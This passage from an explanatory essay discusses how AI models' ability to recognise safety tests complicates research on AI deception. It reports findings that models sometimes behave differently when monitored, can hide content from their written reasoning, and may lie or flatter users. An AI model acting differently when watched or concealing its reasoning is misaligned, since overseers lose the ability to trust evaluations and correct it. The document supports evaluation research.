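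*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

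A model's suspicion that the scenario isn't real could bias the results in either direction. If the model recognises a safety test, it may be more honest than it would be with a real customer, so the experiment would underestimate deception. But if it takes the scenario as fiction, it may play a greedy salesperson because it thinks that fits the story and nobody can be hurt. Shkolnikov's trading models may have done something similar when told to maximise returns.

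Comparing two versions of a task removes this problem only if both look equally like a test. A note telling an agent to avoid a refund "by any means available" looks more like a test than a request to follow company policy does. Claude Opus 5 may also have detected a test when Xu and colleagues combined four temptations. Some of the apparent response to incentives could therefore be a response to an unrealistic prompt.

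A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes it harder to separate the model from the situation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 told almost no lies in KnownLieBench, but their rates alone can't show whether the models are honest or just recognised the set-up. Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none is only weak evidence that it suspected nothing. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found some models can solve fairly hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can leave particular content out of it when told to.

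Some of the evidence is less exposed to this problem. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false claim swayed models about as much when only a private grader would see the answer, so that kind of sycophancy doesn't seem to depend much on the audience. The records of ordinary Claude conversations come from real users, and the researchers who said goodbye to companion apps did so on the products customers use. A similar study could send realistic travel requests to real booking sites and compare the recommendations with the cheapest suitable flights. The assistants would have less reason to suspect a test, but the researchers usually wouldn't know the site's commissions or its instructions to the model.
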